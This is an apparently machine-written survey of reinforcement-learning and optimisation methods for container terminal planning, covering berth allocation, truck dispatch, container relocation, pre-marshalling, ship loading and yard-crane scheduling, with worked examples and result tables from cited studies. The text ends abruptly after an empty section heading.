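# Reinforcement-learning planners for container yards and cranes, and how they fail

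## Container terminals, their scheduling decisions and reinforcement learning

A container terminal is the part of a port where containers move between ships and land transport. Large cranes lift the containers on and off the ships, vehicles carry them to and from a storage yard, and a second set of cranes stacks them there until a truck, a train or another ship collects them. Every few seconds the terminal must decide which machine handles which container next. Terminals have long made these decisions with fixed rules and mathematical optimisation. Since at least 2011 researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a computer program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

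### One import container, from ship to gate

An import container arrives on a ship, which first needs a berth, a stretch of quay where it can moor while cranes work on it. *Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Scheduling in Port Operations* (Makhado, Paepae and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 papers on this stage of planning. In some of these papers, the quay is divided into fixed places for one ship each, but in most, a ship can moor anywhere along it, which wastes less space. Some planners assume that every ship is already in port, which makes the problem easier, while others more realistically allow for ships arriving early or late.

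Once the ship has a berth, the terminal decides which quay cranes will work on it and in what order each crane takes its containers. A quay crane moves containers between ship and shore. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Truck Task Dispatching Optimization Problem*, a doctoral thesis on a terminal at the Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan, Jin (2024) treats the quay crane as the bottleneck of the operation. It is expensive, and its pace determines how long the ship stays, so almost all other scheduling serves to keep it busy. Terminal operators also have a contractual reason to keep it busy, because they agree on service times for each vessel with shipping companies, according to *Literature Classification on Dispatching of Container Terminal Vehicles*.

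The quay crane lowers our container onto a truck with a driver or a driverless automated guided vehicle (AGV), either of which must be under the crane before it can let go. An automated lifting vehicle can pick a container up from the ground, so the crane can set its load down and carry on. The dispatching decision is which vehicle fetches which container. At the terminal that Jin studied, each quay crane works through an ordered list of tasks, and only the first task on each list can be assigned. When a truck finishes a job, the dispatcher therefore has at most one option for each quay crane with work left, and a few seconds to choose.

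Our container also needs a storage slot. The yard consists of blocks. Each block is divided crosswise into bays, each bay holds several stacks of containers, and each level of a stack is a tier. A container's address therefore consists of its block, bay, stack and tier numbers. A yard crane at the block lifts the container off the truck and puts it in its slot. Several trucks may be waiting there at once, so the terminal must also decide the order in which the crane serves them.

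Later a truck from outside the port passes the gate, where sensors or clerks record it, and drives to the block. The yard crane retrieves the container, perhaps after a relocation (an unproductive move of another container stacked on top), and the truck leaves. Throughout, the terminal operating system tracks the location of every container and machine and issues the work orders. Any planner, learned or not, depends on this system for information.

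Terminals vary widely in how many of these machines run without a driver. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the ten largest US container ports all had some automation by June 2023, but only four had automated equipment for lifting or moving containers. Terminals usually automate gates first, then cranes, and leave artificial intelligence and other advanced planning software for last. A few operators told GAO that automated equipment stacks containers more densely, and others said it moves them more slowly, but GAO found too little published evidence to draw a broad conclusion. Automation reached cranes before vehicles because cranes move along fixed rails or within defined stacks, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Autonomous straddle carriers, cranes, and internal terminal vehicles* (2026). Most deployments still rely on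 human oversight, especially in abnormal conditions.

A terminal can have either driverless machines or a learned planner without the other. Jin's planner, for example, assigns jobs to trucks with human drivers, who may still choose their own route.

### How a late yard crane stops a quay crane

Suppose one quay crane unloads a ship onto four trucks, A to D, and takes two minutes per container. Each truck drives two minutes to the block, waits one minute while the yard crane lifts the container off, and drives two minutes back. Truck A leaves the quay at minute 0, and the quay crane then loads B, C and D, finishing at minute 6. A returns at minute 5, one minute before the quay crane is ready to load it again.

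Now suppose the yard crane starts a four-minute job for an outside truck just as A arrives at minute 2. A waits until minute 6, is unloaded by minute 7 and reaches the quay at minute 9. By then the quay crane has had no truck to load for three minutes.

The quay crane lost time because of the order in which the yard crane did its work, not because anyone at the quay made a mistake. The storage plan could also have prevented the delay by sending these containers to an equally distant block with a free yard crane. A fifth truck would have cut the loss to one minute, but the terminal would have had to pay for the truck and its driver.

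Jin measures the loss in just this way. The idle time before a quay crane's task i is

idleᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − fᵢ₋₁)

where aᵢ is the moment the truck for task i arrives at the quay crane and fᵢ₋₁ is the moment the crane finishes the task before. In the example that gives 9 − 6 = 3 minutes. The maximum matters, because a truck that comes early saves the quay crane nothing and merely queues. Jin's objective is the sum of these idle times over all tasks and all quay cranes, plus the wait for each crane's first truck.

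Other decisions in the terminal also affect one another. The number of quay cranes on a ship affects how long the ship occupies its berth, which affects where the next ship can go. A container's storage slot determines how far the truck must drive and which yard crane it will wait for. A planner for any one of these decisions does not control the others, so it has to treat them as a source of uncertainty, as Jin points out.

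Mili (2024), in *Optimizing Container Terminal Operations*, compared sequential and joint planning for only two of the decisions on our container's route, the choice of berths and the assignment of quay cranes. Mili solved ten test cases first in sequence (berths, then cranes) and then jointly. The joint plans scored better by less than one per cent, and in one comparison no better, while the computation took roughly 3 to 200 times as long. In a further comparison under tighter conditions, the sequential method returned no plan in two of ten cases, or in five of ten when Mili estimated the ships' handling times differently. The joint method always returned one. The main reason to plan jointly is therefore that separate plans may not fit together in a congested week, rather than the small gain in an ordinary one.

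### Rules, optimisation and replanning

The simplest way to dispatch trucks is to give each quay crane its own group of trucks. Jin reports that many terminals still do this, although the trucks then drive empty much of the time. A more advanced method is the dispatching rule, a fixed formula for choosing the next job from the current situation. The rule may send a truck to the nearest job, to the crane with the shortest queue, or to each crane in turn. Such rules need almost no computation, and a dispatcher can see immediately why a truck went where it did.

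Their weakness is that they are greedy, meaning they rank options by current conditions and ignore later consequences. Under a shortest-distance rule, trucks would keep driving to the blocked yard crane in the example as long as it was the nearest.

Some dispatching rules are better than shortest distance. In 2016 Chen and colleagues designed one that estimates how many trucks can reach each quay crane within a fixed period and how many containers the crane will have to handle in that time, then dispatches trucks according to the balance between the two. It outperformed the method then in use at Meishan, the Ningbo-Zhoushan terminal in Jin's thesis. Researchers usually take the simplest rules as the baseline, the method against which they compare a new planner, but beating only shortest distance is weak evidence that a learned planner performs well.

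Mathematical optimisation starts from the whole problem and searches for the best complete plan. Berth allocation gives the clearest picture of it. Draw the quay along one axis and time along the other, so that each ship becomes a rectangle, with the ship's length on one side and its working time on the other. The task is to place the rectangles without overlap so that

Σᵢ (dᵢ − aᵢ)

is as small as possible, where aᵢ is now ship i's arrival and dᵢ its departure. An exact method such as branch-and-bound splits the set of possible plans into parts and throws out each part that provably cannot contain the best one. It ends with the optimum and a proof. The trouble is that berth allocation is NP-hard, as Makhado and colleagues note, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Jin describes most of the other terminal problems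 in the same terms. For large cases planners turn to search heuristics, for example genetic algorithms, which recombine and mutate good plans and give up the proof in return for speed.

Even a perfect plan soon becomes outdated, because it assumes handling times, driving speeds and a level of yard congestion that all vary. One late truck shifts every task behind it, and according to Jin, the deviations add up until nobody can carry out the plan. Stochastic programming builds this randomness into the model, but the models then tend to become too complex to solve. Makhado and colleagues observe that modelling ship arrivals as random variables also requires detailed historical records, which many ports may not have.

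The obvious remedy is to replan at intervals, or after each disruption, using the latest positions and a limited look ahead. This works as long as the solver can keep up with the terminal's operations. If it has only a few seconds per truck, it must either plan a short way ahead or stop before it has found a good plan. Frequent replanning also disrupts work, because each new plan may cancel orders that drivers and crane operators have already begun to carry out.

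### Reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, most of the computation happens before the ship arrives. A program repeatedly makes the same kind of decision in a simulated terminal, receives a score after each one, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely. The result is a function that turns a description of the current situation into a decision.

Reinforcement learning formalizes a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a numerical reward r after each action. For truck dispatching, the state might hold the positions of the trucks, the queues at the cranes and the remaining tasks. The action assigns a task to the truck that has just become free. The reward might be minus the number of seconds that quay cranes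 have stood idle since the previous decision.

The "Markov" assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. In a real terminal this holds only as far as the state description includes everything that matters. If the description leaves out that a yard crane has just begun a four-minute job, two situations with identical inputs will turn out differently, and the planner cannot learn to tell them apart.

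A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In current work it is usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ. Training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a decision at step t:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Its value can strongly affect what the planner learns. In the earlier example, the quay crane fell idle six minutes after truck A set out. If the terminal makes a dispatching decision every ten seconds, 36 decisions lie between the assignment and its penalty. With γ = 0.99, the penalty still counts at about 70 per cent of its size (0.99³⁶). With γ = 0.9, it counts at about 2 per cent, so training hardly connects the idle crane with the assignment that led to it.

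A value function gives the return to expect. The state value V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s] is the average return from state s onwards if the policy stays as it is. The action value Q(s, a) is the same average when the first action is a and the policy makes all later choices. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights θ so that the expected return J rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

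The method runs the policy, then raises or lowers the probability of each action it took in proportion to the return that followed. Many implementations drop the factor γᵗ. The formula contains no transition probabilities, so a sample of simulated runs is enough. This is convenient because nobody can write down the probability that a given yard will be congested in five minutes.

The two most common algorithms in this field use these quantities differently. A deep Q-network (DQN), from 2015, is value-based. It learns the action values by moving its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the planner then takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN can reuse stored experience from older versions of the policy, so it learns more from each simulated hour, but it only works when there are few enough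 actions to compare one by one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, is policy-based. It adjusts the action probabilities directly along the policy gradient, usually with a learned value function to reduce noise, and limits how far a single update can move them. PPO discards its experience after a few updates, so it needs more new simulation, but it can also handle continuous actions, such as setting a speed.

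Both need far more trials than any port could supply. Training often starts from a policy that acts nearly at random, and no terminal would let such a policy handle a real ship. Researchers therefore build a simulator, commonly one that jumps from event to event (a truck arrives, a crane finishes) and skips the time between, so simulating a working day takes a fraction of the day's real length. The simulator can draw crane times at random and slow the trucks down when roads are full. Jin calls such models laborious to build. The difference between the simulator and the real terminal, called the simulator gap, also limits what training can achieve, because the policy adapts to the simulator's cranes and roads.

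Once trained, a policy's weights no longer change, and one pass through the network produces a decision well within the few seconds a dispatcher has. Branch-and-bound, even when stopped early, can give an upper limit on the gap between its best plan and the optimum. A policy network gives no such bound. It returns an action and perhaps a probability, which reflects how strongly training favoured the action rather than how good the action is. Evidence of the policy's quality comes from tests, nearly always in a simulator, and covers only the conditions tested.

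How well a learned planner generalises beyond its training cases is disputed. Jin argues that deep networks generalise well to new cases, and that a new source of uncertainty only has to be added to the simulator and the state description, whereas a hand-made rule would have to be redesigned. But Jin also reviews learned solvers for routing and similar problems, and finds that most models trained on small cases perform worse on large ones.

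A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it is used in, such as denser traffic or a changed yard layout. After such a shift, the network still returns actions as quickly as before, and its output may not show that they have become worse.

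## Where to stack containers and how to retrieve them

Decisions within a single bay are the easiest terminal decisions to study in isolation, because one yard crane works there and traffic does not interfere. For small bays, a computer can also find the best possible plan, so researchers can measure exactly how far a learned planner falls short. Most of the learning research concerns relocating containers rather than choosing their first slots.

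### The container relocation problem

The container relocation problem is to empty a bay in a given order with as few relocations as possible. *The Stochastic Container Relocation Problem* (Galle, Borjian Boroujeni and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual assumptions. The crane can reach only the top container of each stack, and no new containers arrive during the retrieval. Relocated containers stay in the same bay, because moving one to another bay takes far longer. Every relocation counts equally. The planner knows the full retrieval order, so the containers can be numbered in order of departure. In the restricted version of the problem, which matches practice in many yards, the crane relocates a container only if it lies above the one due next. In the unrestricted version, the crane may relocate any top container.

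For example, a yard might have three stacks with a height limit of three, listed from bottom to top as A = 1, 4; B = 3; C = 2, 5. Container 1 leaves first, but container 4 is on top of it, so the crane has to move 4 to B or C.

Suppose it chooses B. Container 1 leaves, which empties A. The crane moves 5 into A to free container 2, which then leaves. Container 4 is on top of 3, so it has to move again, into the empty stack C. Containers 3, 4 and 5 then leave in turn. The total is three relocations.

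Suppose instead it chooses C, which then holds 2, 5, 4. Once 1 has left, the crane must lift both 4 and 5 off container 2, and it can put them only in A, which is empty, or B, which holds container 3. Every way of doing this leaves 4 or 5 on top of a container that departs earlier, so the shortest plan takes four relocations in total. Both first moves use one relocation, so a planner that counts only the immediate relocation rates them equally.

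A simple lower bound is the number of blocking containers, meaning those stacked anywhere above a container that leaves earlier, since each must move at least once. In the example these are 4 and 5, so the bound is two. No plan achieves two, because 4 can only go on top of 3 or 2, which both leave before it, so it must move again. Sharper bounds also count such unavoidable second moves, which here gives three, the true minimum.

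The problem can be modeled as a Markov decision process in which the state is the arrangement of the bay when the next container to be retrieved has something on top of it. The action is the destination stack for the container being moved, and an action mask excludes full stacks and the container's current stack. The reward is −1 per relocation. Retrievals need no decision because it is always right to take the next container as soon as it is on top. With a discount factor of 1, the best achievable return is minus the smallest number of relocations still needed, so in the example the optimal action values are Q(s, B) = −3 and Q(s, C) = −4.

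### Simple rules and exact search

The min-max rule, which Caserta and colleagues published in 2012, is strong competition for learned policies here. Among stacks where every container leaves later than the one to be moved, it picks the stack with the soonest earliest departure, which saves the better stacks for later. If there are no such stacks, it picks the one whose earliest departure is latest. In the example, B and C each hold a container that leaves before container 4. The first to leave B is 3 and the first to leave C is 2, so the rule picks B. If an empty stack counts as having the latest departure of all, the rule goes on to finish in three relocations.

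Borjian, Galle and colleagues (2015), in *Container Relocation Problem*, used the same kind of rule inside an exact method, A* search. The search builds a tree of possible bays, one level per relocation. For a bay D reached after l relocations it computes

L(D) = l + S(D) and U(D) = l + R(D)

where S(D) is a lower bound on the relocations still to come, such as the number of blocking containers, and R(D) is the number the rule would need to finish. If L equals U, the rule's plan is the best one from D onwards. If L is at least as large as the total of the best complete plan so far, D cannot lead to anything better. The search stops exploring D in either case.

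Moving 4 to B and retrieving 1 leaves two blocking containers, which the rule clears in two moves, so L = U = 3. Moving 4 to C also leaves two, so L = 3 and this option cannot improve on the plan already found. The search ends after two bays, with a proof that three relocations are the minimum.

The relocation problem is NP-hard, and the search tree grows exponentially on some bays. Borjian and colleagues nevertheless found the optimum on most medium-sized bays. They also proved that as a bay of fixed height gets wider, the expected minimum number of relocations approaches the number of blocking containers. With many stacks to choose from, there is nearly always one where a blocking container will never have to move again. Simple rules are therefore close to optimal in very wide bays, so a learned policy can improve on them only slightly.

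Researchers are also still developing exact methods. *The Optimization of Container Relocation in Terminal Yards* (2025) covers the restricted problem, and *An Enhanced Iterative Deepening Search Algorithm for the Unrestricted Container Rehandling Problem* (2025) covers the unrestricted one. Both build on iterative deepening, which first looks for a plan that needs no more relocations than the lower bound, then raises the limit by one each time it finds none.

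### Policies trained for one bay size

Wei, Wie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of Container Relocation Problem via Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on the unrestricted problem with a more elaborate reward than minus one per relocation. The policy gained 1 for each container retrieved, lost 0.1 for each step, and lost more if it repeated a move that had just failed. Without that last penalty, training produced policies that kept trying the same impossible move.

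They tested at least 1,000 random layouts for each bay size. The table gives average relocations per bay. Beam search, a tree search that keeps only the few most promising bays at each level, was the best or joint best of the three published methods they used for comparison.

| Bay (stacks × tiers) | Containers | Learned policy | Beam search | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
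| 3 × 4 | 9 | 5.71 | 5.67 | 5.06 |
| 4 × 3 | 10 | 4.51 | 4.85 | 4.15 |
| 4 × 4 | 13 | 8.62 | 8.43 | not computed |
| 5 × 3 | 13 | 5.77 | 5.75 | not computed |

Wei and colleagues put the error from random layouts at about 5 per cent, and only the 7 per cent lead in the 4 × 3 bay is clearly larger. Even that lead may not come from better decisions, because the learned policy could move any top container, while the three published methods seem to have solved the restricted problem. All three average exactly 3.38 on the smallest bay, which suggests that they reached the optimum for that problem.

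The speed comparison also overstates the policy's advantage. The policy answers within 0.1 seconds, while the search that found the optimum took an average of 12 minutes per 4 × 3 layout, but that search enumerated moves without the bounds that make A* fast. Some training runs also collapsed without warning, and the team had to adjust the learning rate (the size of each weight update) during training to prevent this.

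*A Double Deep Q-Learning Approach to the Container Relocation Problem* (Bravo, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from São Paulo, allows a cleaner comparison. It treats the restricted problem with a reward of −1 per relocation. Double Q-learning is a variant of DQN that uses one copy of the network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate. Bravo trained a separate network for each bay size on 30,000 random bays, which took about half an hour for the largest size, and tested it on 40 standard bays per size. The table compares some of the results for the stronger of two network designs with those of a 2019 ant colony method, a search heuristic that builds many plans at random and favours moves that worked well before.

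| Bay (stacks × tiers) | Containers | Learned policy | Ant colony | Optimum | Learned policy's excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 | 12 | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.18 | 9% |
| 8 × 5 | 24 | 12.15 | 10.65 | 10.65 | 14% |
| 4 × 6 | 16 | 12.58 | 10.20 | 10.20 | 23% |
| 7 × 6 | 28 | 19.62 | 16.12 | 16.12 | 22% |
| 4 × 7 | 20 | 19.65 | 15.42 | 15.42 | 27% |
| 5 × 7 | 25 | 24.85 | 18.95 | 18.85 | 32% |

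The ant colony method is optimal or nearly optimal throughout, and Bravo reports that it too takes negligible time. The learned policy therefore has no advantage in quality or speed on these bays. The stronger network's gap to the optimum stays roughly constant as bays get wider but grows markedly with each extra tier, although Bravo writes that it stays constant as bays grow.

Bravo's optimal results also fit the theory of Borjian and colleagues. In a randomly filled stack, the container at level k blocks nothing if it leaves before all those beneath it, which has probability 1/k. The five-tier bays start with three containers per stack, so each stack holds 3 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 1.17 blocking containers on average. The average optimum is about 32 per cent above the expected number of blocking containers with four stacks, and about 14 per cent above it with eight.

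Bravo chose the training settings and the checkpoint from each run by their scores on the same 40 bays that the table reports, so results on new bays would probably be somewhat worse. The best run for the 7 × 6 bay used a discount factor of 0.926, so a relocation ten steps ahead counted only 46 per cent as much as an immediate one. The training objective therefore differed from the total number of relocations, which the test measured.

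### How an attention-based policy handles different bays

The network of Wei and colleagues takes a list of numbers of fixed length. For S stacks and T tiers, their formula gives

S × (S + 4 + T(T + 2))

inputs, which is 92 for a bay of four stacks and three tiers and 120 for five stacks. A network with 92 inputs has no weights for the other 28 numbers. A terminal with bays of several sizes would need a network for each, and both Wei and colleagues and Bravo found that the best training settings changed with the bay size.

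An attention-based policy avoids this by applying the same weights to every stack. In a simple version, it works as follows.

First, each stack becomes a short vector xᵢ of departure numbers, with zeros for empty slots. In the earlier example, A is (1, 4, 0), B is (3, 0, 0) and C is (2, 5, 0). The same matrix W turns each xᵢ into a longer vector, hᵢ = W xᵢ.

So far the description of B contains nothing about the other stacks. The attention step changes that. Three more matrices turn each description into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the network computes

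αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight αᵢⱼ determines how much stack j contributes to the new description of stack i. Training can adjust the matrices so that B's description reflects, for example, that C holds a container due out sooner.

The network then combines the average of all the descriptions with the description of the source stack, here A, into a context vector c. Each possible destination gets a score uᵢ, the product of c and a transformed hᵢ′. The action mask sets the scores of the source stack and of full stacks to minus infinity, and the policy is

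π(i | s) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

If B scored 1.5 and C 0.5, the policy would choose B with 73 per cent probability. The move changes the bay, so the policy then repeats the whole computation.

None of the matrices depends on the number of stacks, so a sixth stack just adds one term to each sum and one more score. The order of the stacks makes no difference either, which suits the problem because all relocations count equally. Height does matter, because xᵢ in this version has one entry per tier. A taller bay needs either spare entries from the start or a network that processes each stack container by container. Even a network that can accept a larger bay may not choose well in it.

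Liu, Ye and Zhang (2023) published *Dynamic Attention Model*, a relocation policy of this family, with its code. One example command takes weights trained on 20 containers in five stacks of six tiers and applies them to 24 containers in six stacks of the same height. The program samples 240 plans per bay rather than relying on the network's first answer, and spreads them over 40 copies of the bay with the stacks in shuffled order.

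Liu, Ye and Zhang report that shuffling the stacks improves the results, but they cannot explain why, since their model is supposed to ignore stack order. They say a robotics conference rejected the paper for this reason. If the model ignores stack order, shuffled copies have the same action probabilities, and 240 samples of the original bay should do as well on average. A real gain would mean that some part of the program depends on stack order.

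Later planners commonly search around the network's choices to improve them. In *Optimizing container relocation operations by using deep reinforcement learning*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2025) combined a trained network with beam search. They report optimal or near-optimal plans for small problems, and good plans for large ones in much less time than existing algorithms. The operator can widen the beam to get better plans or narrow it to get plans sooner.

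Others combine learning with conventional methods. Bravo describes a 2020 method that uses a classifier trained on exact solutions to decide which branches of a search tree to cut, and a 2025 method that uses a heuristic to set the starting values for Q-learning. *Research on artificial intelligence-driven container relocation problem for green ports* (Zheng, Sha and colleagues, 2025) also combines heuristic search with machine learning. Such hybrids keep some of the strengths of search, but they make it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the learned part.

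### Choosing the first slot and re-sorting the yard

Good stacking on arrival prevents relocations later. In *Container stacking optimization based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2023; not the Jin of the Ningbo-Zhoushan thesis) trained an attention-based policy to assign arriving containers to stacks so as to minimise blockages at retrieval. The containers arrive in a fixed order, and each stack has limited capacity.

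They claim in their abstract that the policy beats the best existing method by 54 per cent on medium-sized problems and by 80 per cent on large ones. These margins are much larger than any in the relocation results above, and they warrant caution. The comparison includes stacking rules, a heuristic search and mathematical programming, and mathematical programming can do badly on a large problem because it runs out of time. A percentage can also exaggerate a small difference, since going from five blockages to one is an 80 per cent improvement. They also claim good results on unseen problem sizes.

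Zhang, Wang and Yuan (2023), in *Novel models and algorithms for location assignment for outbound containers*, solved small cases for export containers exactly with dynamic programming, then trained neural networks to imitate the optimal solutions and used them on large cases. Imitation needs no trial and error, but it is an option only where an exact method can solve at least small cases to provide training examples.

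A terminal can also repair a badly stacked bay before the trucks come. This is pre-marshalling: the crane re-sorts the bay in quiet hours, without removing anything, until no container lies on top of one that leaves earlier. In the example bay this takes four moves:

1. Container 5 goes onto A, which now holds 1, 4, 5.
2. Container 2 goes onto B, which leaves C empty.
3. Container 5 goes into C.
4. Container 4 goes onto 5.

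The bay is now A = 1; B = 3, 2; C = 5, 4, and all five containers can leave without a relocation. The crane has made four unproductive moves, one more than in the best retrieval plan, but it made them while no truck was waiting.

In *A branch and price procedure for the container premarshalling problem*, van Brink and van der Zwaan (2014) proved that pre-marshalling is NP-hard even when the stack height is fixed, and gave an exact algorithm. *Deep Learning Assisted Heuristic Tree Search for the Container Pre-marshalling Problem* (2017) used neural networks to guide a tree search, and trained them on near-optimal solutions rather than with reinforcement learning. More recently, Qin, Tao and Zhang (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a related problem in *A reinforcement learning approach to solve the stochastic Container Trans-Marshalling Problem*.

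### Loading a ship from the yard

The planner often has more freedom with export containers, because any container of the right type may fill a given slot on the ship, so it can choose the one that is easiest to reach. Saikia, Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary RL for Container Loading*, applied deep reinforcement learning to this choice and believed they were the first to do so. Their simulator presented one suitable container at a time, and the policy either accepted it or moved on to another, so there were only two actions regardless of the yard's size.

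Saikia and colleagues trained their policy on synthetic problems with 49 containers in seven stacks and 15 ship slots to fill. On test problems of the same kind, the best version of the policy found the optimum 47 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a rule without look-ahead and 58 per cent for a rule that also considers the next slot. On 11 real problems, the policy was never worse than the rule without look-ahead and was better on five, but it again did worse than the rule that looks one slot ahead. They attribute this to differences between the synthetic training data and the real data, in which container types varied less.

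Verma, Saikia and colleagues (2019) went on to full-sized ships in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Container Selection and Ship Load Sequencing*, using data from three real ships with 130 to 1,391 slots. The state covered only a fixed number of upcoming slots and nearby containers and described container types by how soon the ship would need them, so the same network could serve any ship and yard.

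The policy was trained on Ships 1 and 2, then tested on those and on Ship 3, which was new to it. On Ship 3, its best plan needed 28 shuffles (containers lifted out of the way). The best plans from two search heuristics, a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing, needed 30 and 31, and a greedy rule needed 43. The policy averaged 35 over repeated runs, so its lead over the search heuristics depends on running it several times and keeping the best plan. On Ship 1, the policy took 515 seconds and simulated annealing took 177.

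The simulator also made the problem easier than the relocation problem by returning every shuffled container to its original stack, so a bad relocation could never create a new blockage in another stack.

*An Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method for Container Relocation in Container Terminal Yard* (Zhang and Cai, 2021) studies relocations during loading. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from experts' decisions, so a programmer doesn't have to write one. In the paper's tests, the method reached the minimum number of relocations more often than the usual terminal rules did. In badly stacked bays, those rules were not always better than random choices. Researchers have since used loading to compare learning algorithms, as in *A Benchmark Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025).

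### When the retrieval order is only partly known

Wei et al. and Bravo gave their policies the complete retrieval order. Terminals seldom know this order for import containers because it depends on when trucks arrive. Many terminals run appointment systems in which drivers book a time window, so the terminal knows, for example, which containers will leave between 9:00 and 9:30, but not in what order.

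The stochastic relocation problem of Galle and colleagues describes this situation. Containers with the same window form a batch. The order of the batches is known, but every order within a batch is equally likely. The objective is to minimize the expected number of relocations. In the batch model, which suits a busy terminal where trucks queue, the terminal learns the order of a whole batch just before retrieving it. In the older online model, it learns the order one container at a time.

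A small example shows why the missing information matters. Stack A holds container 1 with container b on top, and stacks B and C hold one container each. All except container 1 belong to the next batch. The crane has to move b before that batch's retrieval order is known.

If the planner knew the full departure order, it would put b on a container that leaves later. That is possible unless b leaves last, which happens one time in three, so the average is 1⅓ relocations. Without the order, b is equally likely to leave before or after the container beneath it, wherever it goes. The average then rises to 1½, and no policy can lower it because the information about the order does not exist yet.

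Uncertainty also changes which move is best. Suppose B held two containers of the batch instead of one. A container placed on h others in random order has to move again with probability h/(h + 1), which is 1/2 on C and 2/3 on B. C, the shorter stack, is therefore the better choice. Always choosing the shortest stack is an old rule called leveling. Galle and colleagues conjecture from their computations that leveling is optimal when every remaining container is equally likely to leave next.

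A policy trained on complete orders cannot represent this uncertainty. Its input needs a definite number for each container, so the terminal would have to fill in a guess, which the network would process as if it were a known order. In the last example, a guessed order could make B look safe when it is the riskier stack. Handling uncertainty properly requires a state that shows which containers share a batch and a simulator that draws the order within each batch at random during training.

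The terminal may not need the whole retrieval order, however. Borjian and colleagues studied a version of the problem in which part of the order is known at the start and the rest is revealed later, all at once. When 50 to 75 per cent of the order was known at the start, the average number of relocations was very close to the number with full information. A terminal with no appointment system could therefore avoid more relocations by introducing one than by using a better algorithm.

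Predictions are another source of partial information. *Regulating the imbalance for the container relocation problem* (Bravo, Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) first predicted each container's pickup date and then trained a policy on these predictions. The simulated yard ran for several days, and the retrieval priorities became known only on the day itself. The policy had to limit both relocations and the distance the crane travelled. This is closer to real yard work than a single bay with a known retrieval order, a setup that Wei and colleagues themselves call impractical for terminals.

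Predictions of dwell time, the time a container stays in the yard, help less when the yard is fuller. *Generative AI and Machine Learning Collaboration for Container Dwell Time Prediction* (2026) simulated stacking by predicted dwell time, without reinforcement learning. In the most crowded conditions, after very large ships had unloaded, the predictions cut relocations by an average of 3.92 per cent. In the less crowded scenarios, the reduction rose from 7.62 to 12.66 per cent as occupancy fell. A full yard leaves few stacks to choose from, so even a good prediction seldom changes where a container can go. The result for the fullest yards is also the least certain, because the simulation sent containers that no longer fitted to a temporary yard and did not count their relocations.

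## Scheduling quay cranes and yard cranes

The relocation problem concerns one crane in one bay, but a yard crane serves a whole block, often with dozens of bays, and may share its rails with a second crane. A scheduler must decide which job each crane does next so that vehicles wait as little as possible and the cranes don't block each other. Quay cranes share a rail along the waterfront, so they can also block each other.

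### Jobs, travel times and cranes that cannot pass

Wang, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated greedy for the yard crane scheduling problem with input/output assignment*, set out a detailed version of the problem for a single crane. Vehicles drop off and collect containers at transfer points at the two ends of the block, and each job moves one container between a transfer point and a slot. The crane cannot pick up a container arriving by ship or by land before its release time. It cannot hand over a container leaving by land until the truck or train has arrived. A container leaving by ship has a due time, and if the crane delivers it early, the container blocks a transfer point until then. The planner chooses the order of the jobs and a transfer point for each.

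The crane's travel time from position i to position j is

tᵢⱼ = |zᵢ − (T + 1)| + max(|xᵢ − xⱼ|, |yᵢ − yⱼ|) + |(T + 1) − zⱼ| + R

where x is the row across the block, y the bay, z the tier, T the highest tier, and R a fixed allowance for relocations if other containers are in the way. The crane lifts the container above the stacks, carries it across and lowers it. The formula takes the maximum because the crane rolls along the block while its trolley moves across, so only the slower movement counts. In a block four tiers high, a move from row 2, bay 5, tier 2 to row 6, bay 15, tier 1 takes 3 + 10 + 4 = 17 time units without relocations. This sets all the crane's speeds to one, a common simplification. Many older studies simplify further and give every job a fixed duration, wherever the container is.

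A second crane on the same rail adds a constraint. If the left crane is at bay p₁ and the right crane at bay p₂, then at every moment

p₁ + s ≤ p₂

where s is the safety distance in bays. The cranes can therefore neither pass nor come too close. Suppose the left crane has a job at bay bᵢ and the right crane has one at bay bⱼ, with bⱼ < bᵢ + s. The two jobs cannot overlap in time, and between them there must be a gap of at least

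τ(bᵢ + s − bⱼ)

where τ is the time a crane takes to move one bay. If the left crane has just finished at bay 12, the right crane wants bay 10, the safety distance is two bays and τ is five seconds, the left crane has to back up four bays. The right crane cannot start for another 20 seconds. The same inequality applies to quay cranes, with the bays of the ship in place of those of the yard.

*Scheduling multiple yard cranes in two adjacent container blocks* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2019) combined these rules with handling times that depend on each container's location. Three yard cranes served two blocks placed end to end and could move between them.

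Many automated blocks have two cranes, one serving the seaward end and one the landward end. A container from a ship may need a slot deep in the landward crane's half. *A new solution approach for the twin yard crane scheduling problem* (Oladugba, Gheith and Eltawil, 2023) studies the usual remedy, a handshake area where one crane puts the container down and the other picks it up later. This requires a second lift, but neither crane has to clear the way for the other. The handshake area has a large effect on the makespan, the time until the last job is finished.

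### One decision, step by step

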